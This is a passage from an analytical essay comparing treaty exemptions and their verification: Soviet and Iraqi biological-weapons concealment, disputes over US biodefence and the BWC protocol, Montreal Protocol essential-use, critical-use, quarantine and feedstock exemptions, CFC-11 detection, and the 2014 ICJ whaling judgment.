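The main evidence of the programme's purpose came from people who had worked in it. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg writes that Party documents show Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying it.

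Gorbachev agreed to let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on all the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The two sides had spent months negotiating the terms, and the institutes used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of some laboratories. At an institute in Siberia, technical staff said that they were working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that test chambers were equipment for agricultural projects.

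A second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, arrived in the United States in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, so he could confirm that Soviet officials had deceived the visitors. That year, under American pressure, Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March 1992. He promised to close it but left the same military officials in their posts.

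In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another's non-military biological sites. The inspectors visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, including Obolensk again. At the three new sites they found signs of activity since 1975 that did not fit the claimed civilian purpose, such as large-scale production equipment in hardened buildings and space for weapon-filling lines. They did not find what Kelly calls a "smoking gun".

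The agreement allowed only four visits in the first round, and Russia defined a site by its legal ownership. So when a suspect institute shared its grounds with another, the team could enter the second one only by giving up a visit elsewhere. Russia also insisted on return visits to American and British sites, and the inquiry into Soviet cheating thus became an exchange of accusations. Russia never opened its military laboratories. The talks gradually stopped, and a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 went unanswered.

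American and European programmes that paid to convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian work later achieved some of what the inspections had not, because they gave outsiders regular access to the sites. Leitenberg considers that access good evidence of legitimate work there. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when he wrote in 2014. According to Zilinskas, since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials have again said that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

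### Al Hakam

Iraq also disguised a weapons plant as a civilian factory. In the late 1980s it built Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, as its main factory for biological weapons. Iraq had signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War. When UN inspectors came that year, Iraqi officials told them that Al Hakam made protein for animal feed.

The inspectors were suspicious but could not prove anything for almost four years. They made progress by applying the quantity test to suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria in a single year, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not say where much of the rest had gone. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents. After Hussein Kamel defected the following month, it also admitted that it had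 put them into weapons. The UN supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996.

Al Hakam is the best evidence that inspectors can expose a biological programme under civilian cover. But the inspectors there needed four years, even though the Security Council had authorised them to go anywhere in a defeated country, which is far more power than any treaty is likely to give.

### American biodefence and the edge of the law

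On 4 September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad reported in The New York Times (*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*) that the United States had been running secret research that copied the main steps a state or terrorist group would take to build a biological arsenal, and that some officials thought the work tested the treaty's limits. According to Brugger's (2001) summary of the disclosures in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, the government had built a production facility and a model of a biological bomb, and planned to make a new strain of anthrax.

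The White House called the programme purely defensive (RFE/RL (2001)). Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, said that the United States had complied with the convention throughout and that the anthrax research would help to ensure that the American vaccine worked (USINFO (2001)). Article I supports this defence for the anthrax research, because it allows agents for protective purposes and nobody can test a vaccine against a new strain without having the strain. The production facility is also fairly easy to defend, because its staff used harmless bacteria to learn whether terrorists could assemble such a plant undetected.

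The bomb is harder to justify. Article I makes an exception for protective purposes in its first paragraph, which covers agents and toxins, but not in its second, which covers weapons and means of delivery. A defender of the project can reply that the second paragraph covers only devices designed for hostile purposes, and that the Americans built this one to study a threat. Officials also said the model lacked parts a working bomb needs. Studying a threat is a reasonable defence for building an incomplete model, but it would be a poor one for building a complete bomb, since any government could say it was only studying the bomb it had built.

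Rosenberg and Leitenberg (2001) raised a broader objection in *Who's Afraid of a Germ Warfare Treaty?*, arguing that no defensive measures can protect a civilian population from biological weapons. If so, such a programme protects people less than its supporters suppose and gives other countries a reason to start their own. Their claim is too sweeping for anthrax, which does not spread from person to person and which doctors can treat with antibiotics if they start early. The point about other countries is stronger, because if Russia had secretly built a germ factory and a model bomb, American officials would probably have treated them as evidence of an offensive programme.

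Clarke said the anthrax work was needed for a better vaccine, the same explanation the officers at Compound 19 had given for theirs. It was probably true in the American case, but a foreign government had neither the means nor the right under the convention to check it.

### Declarations and the failed protocol

The parties first tried to repair the convention with a system of yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, which they agreed in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Governments are asked to report their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons work. The declarations are not legally binding and nobody verifies them. The share of parties filing one in a given year did not pass half until the 2020s. The Soviet Union took part from the first round in 1987, while Biopreparat was at its height. In a 2002 paper, the British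 government conceded that the declarations had suffered from being voluntary (discussed in Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*).

The second attempt was much more ambitious. In 1994 the parties set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol, and by 2001 it had a nearly complete draft. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. A new organisation would have made routine visits to some of these sites and investigated suspected violations.

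The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, a few weeks before the newspaper report on its secret research. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the main US objections were that the protocol would not detect cheating, would let cheats claim that they complied, and would expose commercial secrets and information about biodefence. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) observe in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that other governments had known that Washington disliked the text, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well.

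The objection about commercial secrets came partly from the visits that Russia had demanded in return for allowing visits to its own sites. In February 1994 Russian inspectors went to two sites of the drug company Pfizer, which let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly, who was there, thought the visits unlikely to damage the company's business, but says they sent "shock waves" through the American pharmaceutical industry and contributed to the rejection of the protocol. Evans Medical in Liverpool had a Russian visit the following month and handled it comfortably, with government advisers on hand. Chemical companies had also accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by then, so the fear of losing trade secrets looks exaggerated.

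The American position hardened at the review conference that autumn. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, offered alternatives such as national criminal laws and international investigations of suspicious outbreaks. A state under investigation would have had to give the team access to the outbreak site but would have kept control of the area. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the protocol group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

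Other countries besides the United States also obstructed the talks. Rissanen notes that China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan called for the talks to resume after the American rejection, although earlier in 2001 they had resisted moving them into their final phase. Some governments may have found the protocol easier to support once it was unlikely to take effect.

### The working group and the proposal to verify with AI

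Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the parties created a working group to consider ways of strengthening the convention, including legally binding measures. The group began meeting in 2023. At the end of 2024 it failed to agree on a package that would have set up bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, and would have continued the discussion of verification.

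In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. This was a striking change, since the United States had ended the protocol talks, but the effort has not yet produced a verification system under the convention. On 7 December 2026 Guterres told the working group in Geneva that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). It also had no permanent body to assess new science and no mechanism for cooperation.

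Software could help an inspectorate by comparing a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and identifying sites that do not match. But it would need reliable declarations, and many governments file none. An inspectorate may also have to deal with more kinds of threat. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as risks that AI creates.

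Better detection would also leave the problem of access unsolved. Kelly recalls that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence about the Soviet programme, but it took a defector to make their leaders act on it. If an AI system flagged a laboratory in 2026, other governments would be in much the same position, suspicious of the laboratory but with no right to inspect it.

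### Could inspectors have told defence from offence?

The first American objection to the protocol, that it would not catch cheats, deserves more weight than the one about trade secrets. Every Russian site that Kelly visited could have been used for peaceful or military purposes. His team relied on defectors to tell it where to look and which explanations to doubt. Kelly favoured verification, but he expected that no procedure then available could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons.

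Inspection works better on factories than on laboratories. A small team altering a pathogen to test a vaccine may use the same rooms and equipment as a team altering it for a weapon, and keep similar records. Inspecting the American anthrax project would not have settled the argument about its purpose. Preparations for war, however, need production capacity, buildings and supplies that vaccine work does not, and inspectors noticed these in both Russia and Iraq. If the convention had allowed inspections from 1975, they probably would not have stopped Soviet research, but they would have made the reserve plants much harder to explain.

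Regular declarations and visits would also have changed the American dispute, even without revealing anyone's intentions, because the government would have had to describe its biodefence work in advance and answer questions about it. Administration officials said in 2001 that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. A state with a sound defensive purpose may have good reasons for secrecy, since an enemy could use a list of the weaknesses in its vaccines. But secrecy also makes the state's legitimate work hard to distinguish from another state's cheating.

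The lack of inspections can harm countries that comply with the convention. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both governments said were doing public-health research. Russia asked the Security Council to investigate, but only Russia and China voted in favour. Russia had produced no convincing evidence, but Ukraine had no record of international inspections under the convention to cite in response.

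## The Montreal Protocol: exemptions granted by amount and for a limited time

Under the Montreal Protocol, a government that wants to keep using certain banned chemicals must ask the other parties for a specific number of tonnes for a specific year, and they may approve less than it requests. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, leaves each state to decide how much of a pathogen its peaceful work needs.

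The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, is a fair comparison because the chemicals it bans had lawful uses that people valued. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled asthma drugs out of inhalers, and methyl bromide kills pests in soil and cargo. These gases drift into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine and bromine, which destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light.

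The protocol also has several kinds of exemption. *Exemptions from the Class I Phaseout*, an overview by the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists separate ones for inhalers, farming, quarantine and laboratories. Because the same governments agreed to all of them, it is easier to see how an exemption's terms matter here than by comparing the rules for uranium with those for anthrax. The stakes were lower than in arms control, though. No government thought its survival depended on inhalers, and most of those with a reason to cheat were companies looking for cheap chemicals.

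### How a government gets an essential-use exemption

Developed countries had to stop producing and importing CFCs by 1 January 1996. In 1992 the parties agreed how to treat uses that could not stop in time. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", and has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Hairspray fails the first condition, while a hospital refrigerator meets it but fails the second once a suitable alternative coolant is available.

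Even after passing the test, users can get new supplies only if they have taken every economically feasible step to limit how much they need and how much leaks, and if recycled and stockpiled material is insufficient.

An inhaler company that wants, say, 300 tonnes of CFCs applies to its own government, which may nominate the use to the treaty's secretariat at least nine months before the parties' annual meeting. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a standing body of experts, and one of its specialist committees then consider the quantity and purity, how long the need will last, whether existing stocks could meet it, and how to speed up the arrival of substitutes. TEAP reports at least three months before the meeting, and a working group open to all parties discusses the report. At the meeting, the parties authorise a tonnage for that country and year, which the government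 divides among its companies.

The company must go through the process again for later supplies, and TEAP must identify earlier exemptions that no longer qualify. The applicant carries the burden of proof throughout, whereas under the NPT the burden falls on whoever objects.

The rule about existing stocks has mattered most for halons, gases used to put out fires. In 1993 the parties decided that recycled halon could meet every essential need, so they authorised no new production. Aircraft still depend on that stock. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) estimates that halon 1301, which protects engines and cargo holds, will run out in 2035, give or take four years. TEAP suggests that the parties may need to change the nomination process before then, because no single country can work out its yearly needs for civil aviation. The process relies on national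 requests, which do not suit aircraft that refuel in one country and have their extinguishers serviced in another. The parties discussed the problem at a working group in July, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

### Inhalers, from thousands of tonnes to none

Asthma inhalers were the main use of CFCs that qualified as essential. For 1996, the first year of the ban, the parties authorised more than 10,000 tonnes. The table gives some later amounts. The American figures are what the government allocated to companies, the last step in the procedure.

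| Country and year | CFCs for inhalers, tonnes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2005 | 1,820 | EPA |
| United States, 2006 | 1,002 | EPA |
| United States, 2007 | 167 | EPA |
| United States, 2009 | 63 | EPA |
| China, 2013 | 389 | Ozone Secretariat |
| Russia, 2013 | 212 | Ozone Secretariat |
| China, 2014 | 235 | Ozone Secretariat |

China received the last authorisation, for 2015, and no country asked for CFCs for inhalers in 2016.

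The parties tightened the terms over time. In 2000 they decided that CFC inhalers approved after that year would not normally count as essential, which stopped companies from bringing out new products that would need the exemption. In 2003 they decided that, from late 2005, a developed country could get no CFCs unless it had submitted a plan for phasing out inhalers that contained only salbutamol, the most common asthma drug (the rule is quoted in a later Ozone Secretariat paper). The parties also questioned attempts to widen the category. When China requested CFCs for a traditional medicine used in remote areas, they told it that any repeat request would have to explain why the region had no alternatives.

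The transition had drawbacks. In the United States, patented inhalers replaced cheap generic CFC inhalers, and patients paid more. Most replacements used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to cut HFCs too. TEAP reports that the first inhaler with a propellant that causes less warming has now gone on sale in Britain.

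### Methyl bromide and the test of market disruption

Farmers injected methyl bromide into soil before planting, and millers used it to fumigate buildings. Developed countries had to give it up in 2005 and developing countries in 2015, but the parties created a separate "critical use" exemption for these uses in 1997. A use could qualify if losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption and the user had no feasible alternative suited to the crop and local conditions. Inhaler companies had to show a need for health, but under this looser test a strawberry grower's costs could justify an exemption.

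According to PAN North America, which campaigns against pesticides, environmental groups had warned that allowing exemptions on economic grounds would lead to heavier use. The first results supported that warning. For 2005, the year the ban was supposed to take effect, the parties exempted 16,050 tonnes, about 9,500 of them for the United States. The American requests included 2,469 tonnes for strawberry fields and 352 tonnes for turf.

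The amounts then fell steadily, as TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) documents.

| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 |
| 2007 | 10,700 | 9,161 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2020 | 111 | 83 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The small rise in 2015 came when the ban reached developing countries and they became eligible to apply. In most of the years shown, the parties reviewed the requests and granted 14% to 25% less than governments had asked for, but most of the decline came from governments asking for less. The parties gave them some encouragement to do so in 2004, when they decided that applicants should avoid any increase in consumption except in unforeseen circumstances and submit a strategy for ending each use.

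The United States phased out methyl bromide more slowly than most. *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* shows that its authorisations fell from 37% of its 1991 consumption of about 25,500 tonnes in 2005 to 16.7% in 2009. Because other countries were cutting faster, the American share of the world total rose over those years from about 60% to about 80%. The last American exemptions were for 2016.

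The final applicant in TEAP's 2024 round was Canada, which requested 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The exemption had generous terms at first but closed within about twenty years. TEAP received its last critical-use request in 2025 and none in 2026.

### Quarantine: the same gas without a limit

Methyl bromide also kills pests in goods that cross borders. The protocol exempts "quarantine and pre-shipment" uses, meaning treatments against pests that a country wants to keep out and treatments that authorities require shortly before export. Governments don't have to nominate these uses, and the exemption has no cap or expiry date. Each government decides which treatments qualify and reports the amount used afterwards. The drafters had a serious reason for this, since an invasive beetle can do lasting damage to a country's forests and importing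 countries often insist on fumigation.

Reported consumption was about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, roughly 20% less than a few years earlier but slightly more than in 2023. The United States and India account for almost half of the total. Methyl bromide in the atmosphere declined as the controlled uses ended, but TEAP finds that the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019. It estimates that quarantine and pre-shipment treatments release 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year.

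This exemption has also widened by interpretation. The United States is the only party that classes fumigating the soil of plant nurseries as quarantine. Everywhere else this was a controlled use that needed international approval, and governments phased it out through the critical-use process. According to TEAP, American nurseries may have used as much as 1,476 tonnes of methyl bromide under the quarantine label in 2009. Use appears to have fallen since, but TEAP has no accurate figures. The United States published its interpretation, so this is scope drift rather than concealment.

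Some uses go unreported. Recent surveys found methyl bromide in sectors where it was neither approved nor exempt, and atmospheric measurements suggest unexplained emissions in China of 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. TEAP has urged the parties to consider limiting the pre-shipment exemption and exempting only true quarantine uses.

### Laboratories

The laboratory exemption is the protocol's closest equivalent to an exception for science. Chemists need small amounts of banned substances to calibrate instruments and to use as solvents or reagents. Requiring every university to apply through its government for a few grams would have been impractical, so in 1994 the parties created a single worldwide exemption with no tonnage limit.

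The parties to the Protocol set rules for how the exempted chemicals are sold. Suppliers must sell them at high purity and in small containers, such as cylinders under three litres or glass ampoules up to 10 millilitres. The label must warn that the contents deplete the ozone layer and are only for laboratory and analytical use. These conditions are a small burden on chemists, but they make it unprofitable to fill refrigerators or factory tanks with chemicals sold this way.

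The parties can also remove particular uses when alternatives appear. From 2002 the general exemption no longer covered testing for oil in water, testing for tar in road surfaces, or forensic fingerprinting. China still needed carbon tetrachloride for the oil test years later and had to request it by the tonne, as it did for inhalers. In 2019 the parties extended the general exemption indefinitely, though they can still review it. In its 2026 report, TEAP found no compelling new information about laboratory uses, which suggests that the exemption has caused little trouble. It helps that laboratories need only small amounts. An exemption for science would be harder to write this way if the science required industrial quantities.

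### Feedstock, the exemption that outgrew the others

Much larger quantities of the same chemicals go into making other chemicals. HCFC-22, once a common refrigerant, is a raw material for the non-stick plastic on frying pans. The protocol's definition of production excludes any amount used entirely as feedstock in this way. Governments must report these amounts, but they need no permission and face no cap. The reasoning was that a molecule turned into plastic never reaches the ozone layer.

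In 2024, parties reported 1,947,949 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances for use as feedstock, about 120 times the amount of methyl bromide exempted in the first year of critical-use exemptions. HCFC-22 made up half of the total. Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery*.

The exemption depends on factories leaking very little. In 2021 Stephen Andersen and colleagues argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that these emissions mattered and that the parties should narrow the exemption. Luke Western and colleagues reported in *Nature Geoscience* in 2023 that emissions of five CFCs had risen between 2010 and 2020, after the worldwide ban, though their effect on ozone was still small. Three of the five can escape during the manufacture of HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs.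 *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product and feedstock production*, a 2024 study, suggests that official reports omit some CFC production.

*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct estimate. Earlier projections assumed that 0.5% of feedstock production escaped, but the new study puts feedstock-related emissions at 3.6%, as IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* explains. For the 2024 total, that would mean about 70,000 tonnes a year instead of 10,000. The tonnage overstates the harm, because HCFC-22 destroys only about a twentieth as much ozone per tonne as the main CFCs. Even so, Reimann and colleagues calculate that leaks at this rate would delay the ozone layer's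 recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven).

In its report, published a month later, TEAP still says that factories release only a "relatively minor to insignificant quantity", depending on how well they contain the gas. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, since 3.6% is a minor share of a very large amount. But the parties have been slow to respond. They adopted 22 decisions at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, and the main outcomes the Ozone Secretariat describes include no restriction on feedstock. The parties did ask for more analysis of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, because the amounts governments report do not match those in the air.

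### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 was once widely used to make insulating foam. Sunlight destroys about 2% of what is in the atmosphere each year, roughly 100,000 tonnes, so scientists can estimate emissions by simple accounting:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total

If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions replaced the other 50,000. Some emissions were expected even after the 2010 worldwide ban, because old refrigerators and foam keep leaking.

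In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 had slowed by half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although governments were reporting almost no production. The sudden increase pointed to new production, because leaks from old equipment, the other possible explanation, should shrink over time. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* discusses how much that equipment could still release. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. Eighteen of them said they used CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper.

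Matt Rigby and colleagues located much of the source in 2019. They used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of how winds had carried the gas there, to estimate that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. They traced the increase mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts eastern China's share of the global increase at around 60%. The rest is unexplained, partly because large areas of the world have no stations close enough to detect such a source.

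China's government inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and tightened its monitoring of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Two studies published in 2021 found that emissions from the illegal production had largely stopped. By 2019 annual global emissions of CFC-11 had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, to around 52,000 tonnes, and eastern China accounted for most of the fall. The violation was detected and mostly ended within about seven years without any international inspector entering a factory. This was possible because the gas drifted across the border, where it could be measured. Centrifuges and fermenters seldom release evidence that can be detected from another country.

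The method still depends on having instruments in the right places. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed new monitoring stations in underrepresented regions but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries.

### Whether any exemption served as cover

Insulating foam qualified for no exemption, but the feedstock exemption may have helped the foam manufacturers indirectly. Factories may lawfully produce carbon tetrachloride to make other chemicals, and anyone making CFC-11 illegally needs a supply of it. Making 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 chemically requires at least 14,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. That is about 4% of what the world reported as feedstock in 2024, and a gap of that size would be easy to miss in national accounts. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* notes raised emissions of carbon tetrachloride from the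 same region, which suggests that producers made CFC-11 there too. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride have continued, and *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates them at 7,600 tonnes a year, based on about 12,000 air samples.

In a clearer case from the 1990s, smugglers labelled newly made CFCs, many of them from Russia, as recycled and sold them in the United States and Europe. They were exploiting a rule in the protocol that leaves trade in used and recycled CFCs out of a country's limit, because recycling reduces the need for new production. Customs officers could not easily tell purified old gas from new gas.

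Inhaler CFCs offered less opportunity for diversion. They went to a few named drug companies in known amounts, and there is no well-documented case of large-scale diversion. One would expect this if hiding diversion depends on a large lawful trade that few people check, because the exempted tonnages for inhalers were small and closely examined.

### Did substitutes do the work?

A sceptic could say that exemptions shrank because chemists found replacements, and that the yearly decisions merely recorded their progress. Experience under the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants gives this some support. *Data Requirements for Implementing the “Essential-Use” Concept in Chemical Legislation* examined 48 exemptions recommended by that treaty's expert committee. The committee cited a lack of alternatives in 28 of them and a need for health or safety in only six. It never argued that a use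 was critical to the functioning of society. In practice, the availability of substitutes may matter more than how essential a use is.

Substitutes were necessary for phasing out CFC inhalers, since no government would have taken salbutamol away from people with asthma. The American CFC allocation fell by 91% between 2005 and 2007 as companies moved to HFCs. But the first HFC salbutamol inhalers had reached the market by the mid-1990s, and American pharmacies could sell the CFC version until the end of 2008. A company with a cheap, popular product has little reason to withdraw it merely because a rival has developed another. Regulators had to set deadlines, backed by the parties' demand for phase-out plans, before the substitutes actually replaced CFC inhalers.

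Methyl bromide is a harder test because no single chemical replaced it. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that chemical companies could not foresee effective substitutes for all its uses in the near term. Ten years later, American farmers received their last exemption. By then they had adopted a mixture of other fumigants, plastic sheeting and changes in practice, some of them less effective or more expensive. They had a reason to look for alternatives because they expected a smaller allowance each year.

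Strawberry growers also gave up methyl bromide at very different speeds. Spain received an exemption for 556 tonnes in 2005 and almost none in 2007. The United States received an exemption for 2,053 tonnes in 2005 and still had one for 232 tonnes in 2016. Part of the reason is that California restricted the fumigants that Spanish growers had switched to. But whether an alternative counted as feasible also depended partly on how hard a government pushed its farmers, and the parties gave the United States a long time to switch.

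The best evidence on annual renewal comes from comparing methyl bromide's two exemptions. Critical uses, which needed approval every year, fell from 16,050 tonnes to almost nothing. Quarantine and pre-shipment uses, which need no such approval, remain at about 8,000 tonnes. The comparison is imperfect for quarantine, where a treatment must kill practically every insect and the importing country must accept it. It is much fairer for pre-shipment treatment, for which TEAP lists heat, cold, irradiation and several other gases as safer and at least as effective. Pre-shipment use continues despite these substitutes, so substitutes alone cannot explain why the critical-use exemption closed, and annual renewal probably made a real difference.

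New Zealand shows that a government can reduce quarantine use on its own. The country's methyl bromide consumption fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, after the government required fumigators to limit emissions and exporters switched to phosphine or stripped the bark from logs. Part of the reduction only moved the use to India, where some logs now arrive untreated and are fumigated with methyl bromide.

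## Scientific whaling and the 2014 judgment against Japan

Under the whaling convention of 1946, governments issue their own permits for research whaling, much as they decide for themselves what counts as quarantine fumigation under the Montreal Protocol. But in 2014 an international court ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the research exemption.

### Article VIII

Governments agreed the convention after whalers had overhunted one species after another. They wanted to conserve whales and keep the whaling industry going. The convention's members sit on the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, seasons and protected areas. A change to these rules needs a three-quarters majority and does not bind a member that objects in time.

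Article VIII exempts scientific whaling from the convention's other rules. A government may permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", "notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention", with whatever limits on number and other conditions it "thinks fit". It must report each permit to the commission at once and send in scientific information at least once a year. The permit-holder must process the whales as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds. This avoids waste, but it also allows a research programme to supply a meat market.

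The drafters took the permission from a 1937 whaling agreement and added the duty to report. In his dissenting opinion, Owada (2014) recalls that one delegate wanted governments to consult the commission before issuing a permit, but that the conference did not adopt the idea. Since 1979, governments have had to show proposed permits to the commission's Scientific Committee, which can comment on them but not block them. When its members disagree, the committee usually avoids adopting the majority's view.

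### What the moratorium did to the clause

For decades Article VIII hardly mattered. Japan killed 840 whales under permit in the 31 years before the commercial ban, about 27 a year, according to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. A company that wanted whale meat could hunt commercially, so it had no reason to call the hunt research.

In 1982 the commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The wording of Article VIII stayed the same, but a permit was now one of the few lawful ways to hunt large whales. Aboriginal communities could still hunt for subsistence, and a government could exempt itself by objecting to the ban, as Norway did. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection in 1986 under pressure from the United States. The ban took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and the next season Japan began the Japanese Whale Research Program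 under Special Permit in the Antarctic (JARPA).

The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) records two explanations for Japan's scientific whaling. Australia quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the aim was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that the quotation was taken out of context. It said that other governments had justified the moratorium by a lack of data on whale stocks, so it set out to collect the data. Japan's explanation has some support, because the moratorium provided for a review, based on the best scientific advice, by 1990.

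JARPA lasted 18 seasons. Japan first proposed killing 825 minke whales, a fairly small and plentiful species, and 50 sperm whales a year. It dropped the sperm whales and started with 300 minkes, then raised the number to 400, plus or minus 10%, in 1995. The second programme, JARPA II, began in 2005 with a target of 850 minkes, again plus or minus 10%, as well as 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan gave the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that the government supervised and subsidised, and meat sales helped pay for the research. Japan had also started a separate research hunt in the North Pacific in 1994.

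The table gives Japan's average yearly catches, calculated from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. Each Antarctic season is counted in the year it began. The rows for 1987 to 2018 include only whales killed under permit, and the table omits 2019, when Japan switched from permits to commercial whaling.

| Years | Legal basis | Antarctic | North Pacific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
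| 1986 | Commercial | 1,941 | 828 | 2,769 |
| 1987–2004 | Permits (JARPA) | 379 | 87 | 466 |
| 2005–2013 | Permits (JARPA II) | 435 | 314 | 748 |
| 2014–2018 | Permits, after the judgment | 267 | 221 | 488 |
| 2020–2022 | Commercial, outside the convention | 0 | 293 | 293 |

Scientific permits preserved only part of Japan's whaling. The moratorium cut Japan's catch by about five sixths, and under JARPA II the catch recovered to roughly a quarter of its 1986 level. Still, Japan was killing far more whales for research than it had when commercial whaling was legal. It killed about 17,600 whales under permit between 1987 and 2019.

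Catches by Norway, Iceland and Japan suggest that research permits were partly a substitute for commercial whaling. Norway resumed its commercial hunt in 1993 and made its last research catch in 1994. Iceland resumed in 2006 and made its last research catch in 2007. Japan stopped research whaling in 2019, the year it resumed commercial whaling. It would be an unlikely coincidence if all three programmes had answered their research questions just as commercial whaling returned.

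### The court's test

Australia sued Japan in the International Court of Justice in May 2010, and New Zealand intervened on Australia's side. The court can hear a case only if both governments consent. Both had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, Japan in a broad declaration of 2007. The judges unanimously rejected Japan's argument that an Australian reservation about disputed maritime zones excluded this case.

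The main issue was who decides what counts as research. Japan at first wanted the court to intervene only if a government's decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. The court accepted that a government may refuse a permit or set its conditions, but it held that whether the killing is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". After the ruling, Article VIII was no longer a self-judging clause, at least for states that accept the court's jurisdiction.

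Australia proposed a definition of scientific research with four parts: achievable objectives that matter for conservation, suitable methods (with killing as a last resort), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The court declined to adopt it because the judges thought it described well-conceived research, which is a higher standard than the treaty sets. They also saw no need to write their own definition.

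The court divided the treaty's phrase "for purposes of scientific research" in two, asking first whether the programme involved scientific research and then whether the killing was for purposes of that research. It decided the second question by examining whether the programme's "design and implementation are reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". A government can therefore choose its own research questions without the court judging their worth, but the number of whales it kills must be reasonable for answering them. A similar test could apply to other exempted research, including research on AI.

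This test also let the court avoid ruling on Japan's sincerity. A programme can qualify even if an official privately wants to keep whalers employed, as long as the research alone justifies the catch. A government may also sell the meat, but it may not fund the research by killing more whales than the research needs.

### The evidence on numbers

The court readily accepted that JARPA II broadly counted as scientific research, because it collected and analysed data systematically. The decisive question was whether Japan could explain why it needed 850 minke whales a year.

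Japan used a standard formula, which Australia did not dispute, to calculate how many whales it needed to detect a trend. The result depends heavily on how small a change the researchers want to detect and how soon they want to detect it. The table below, taken from Japan's research plan, gives the number of minke whales needed each year to detect a fall in the pregnancy rate from 90%.

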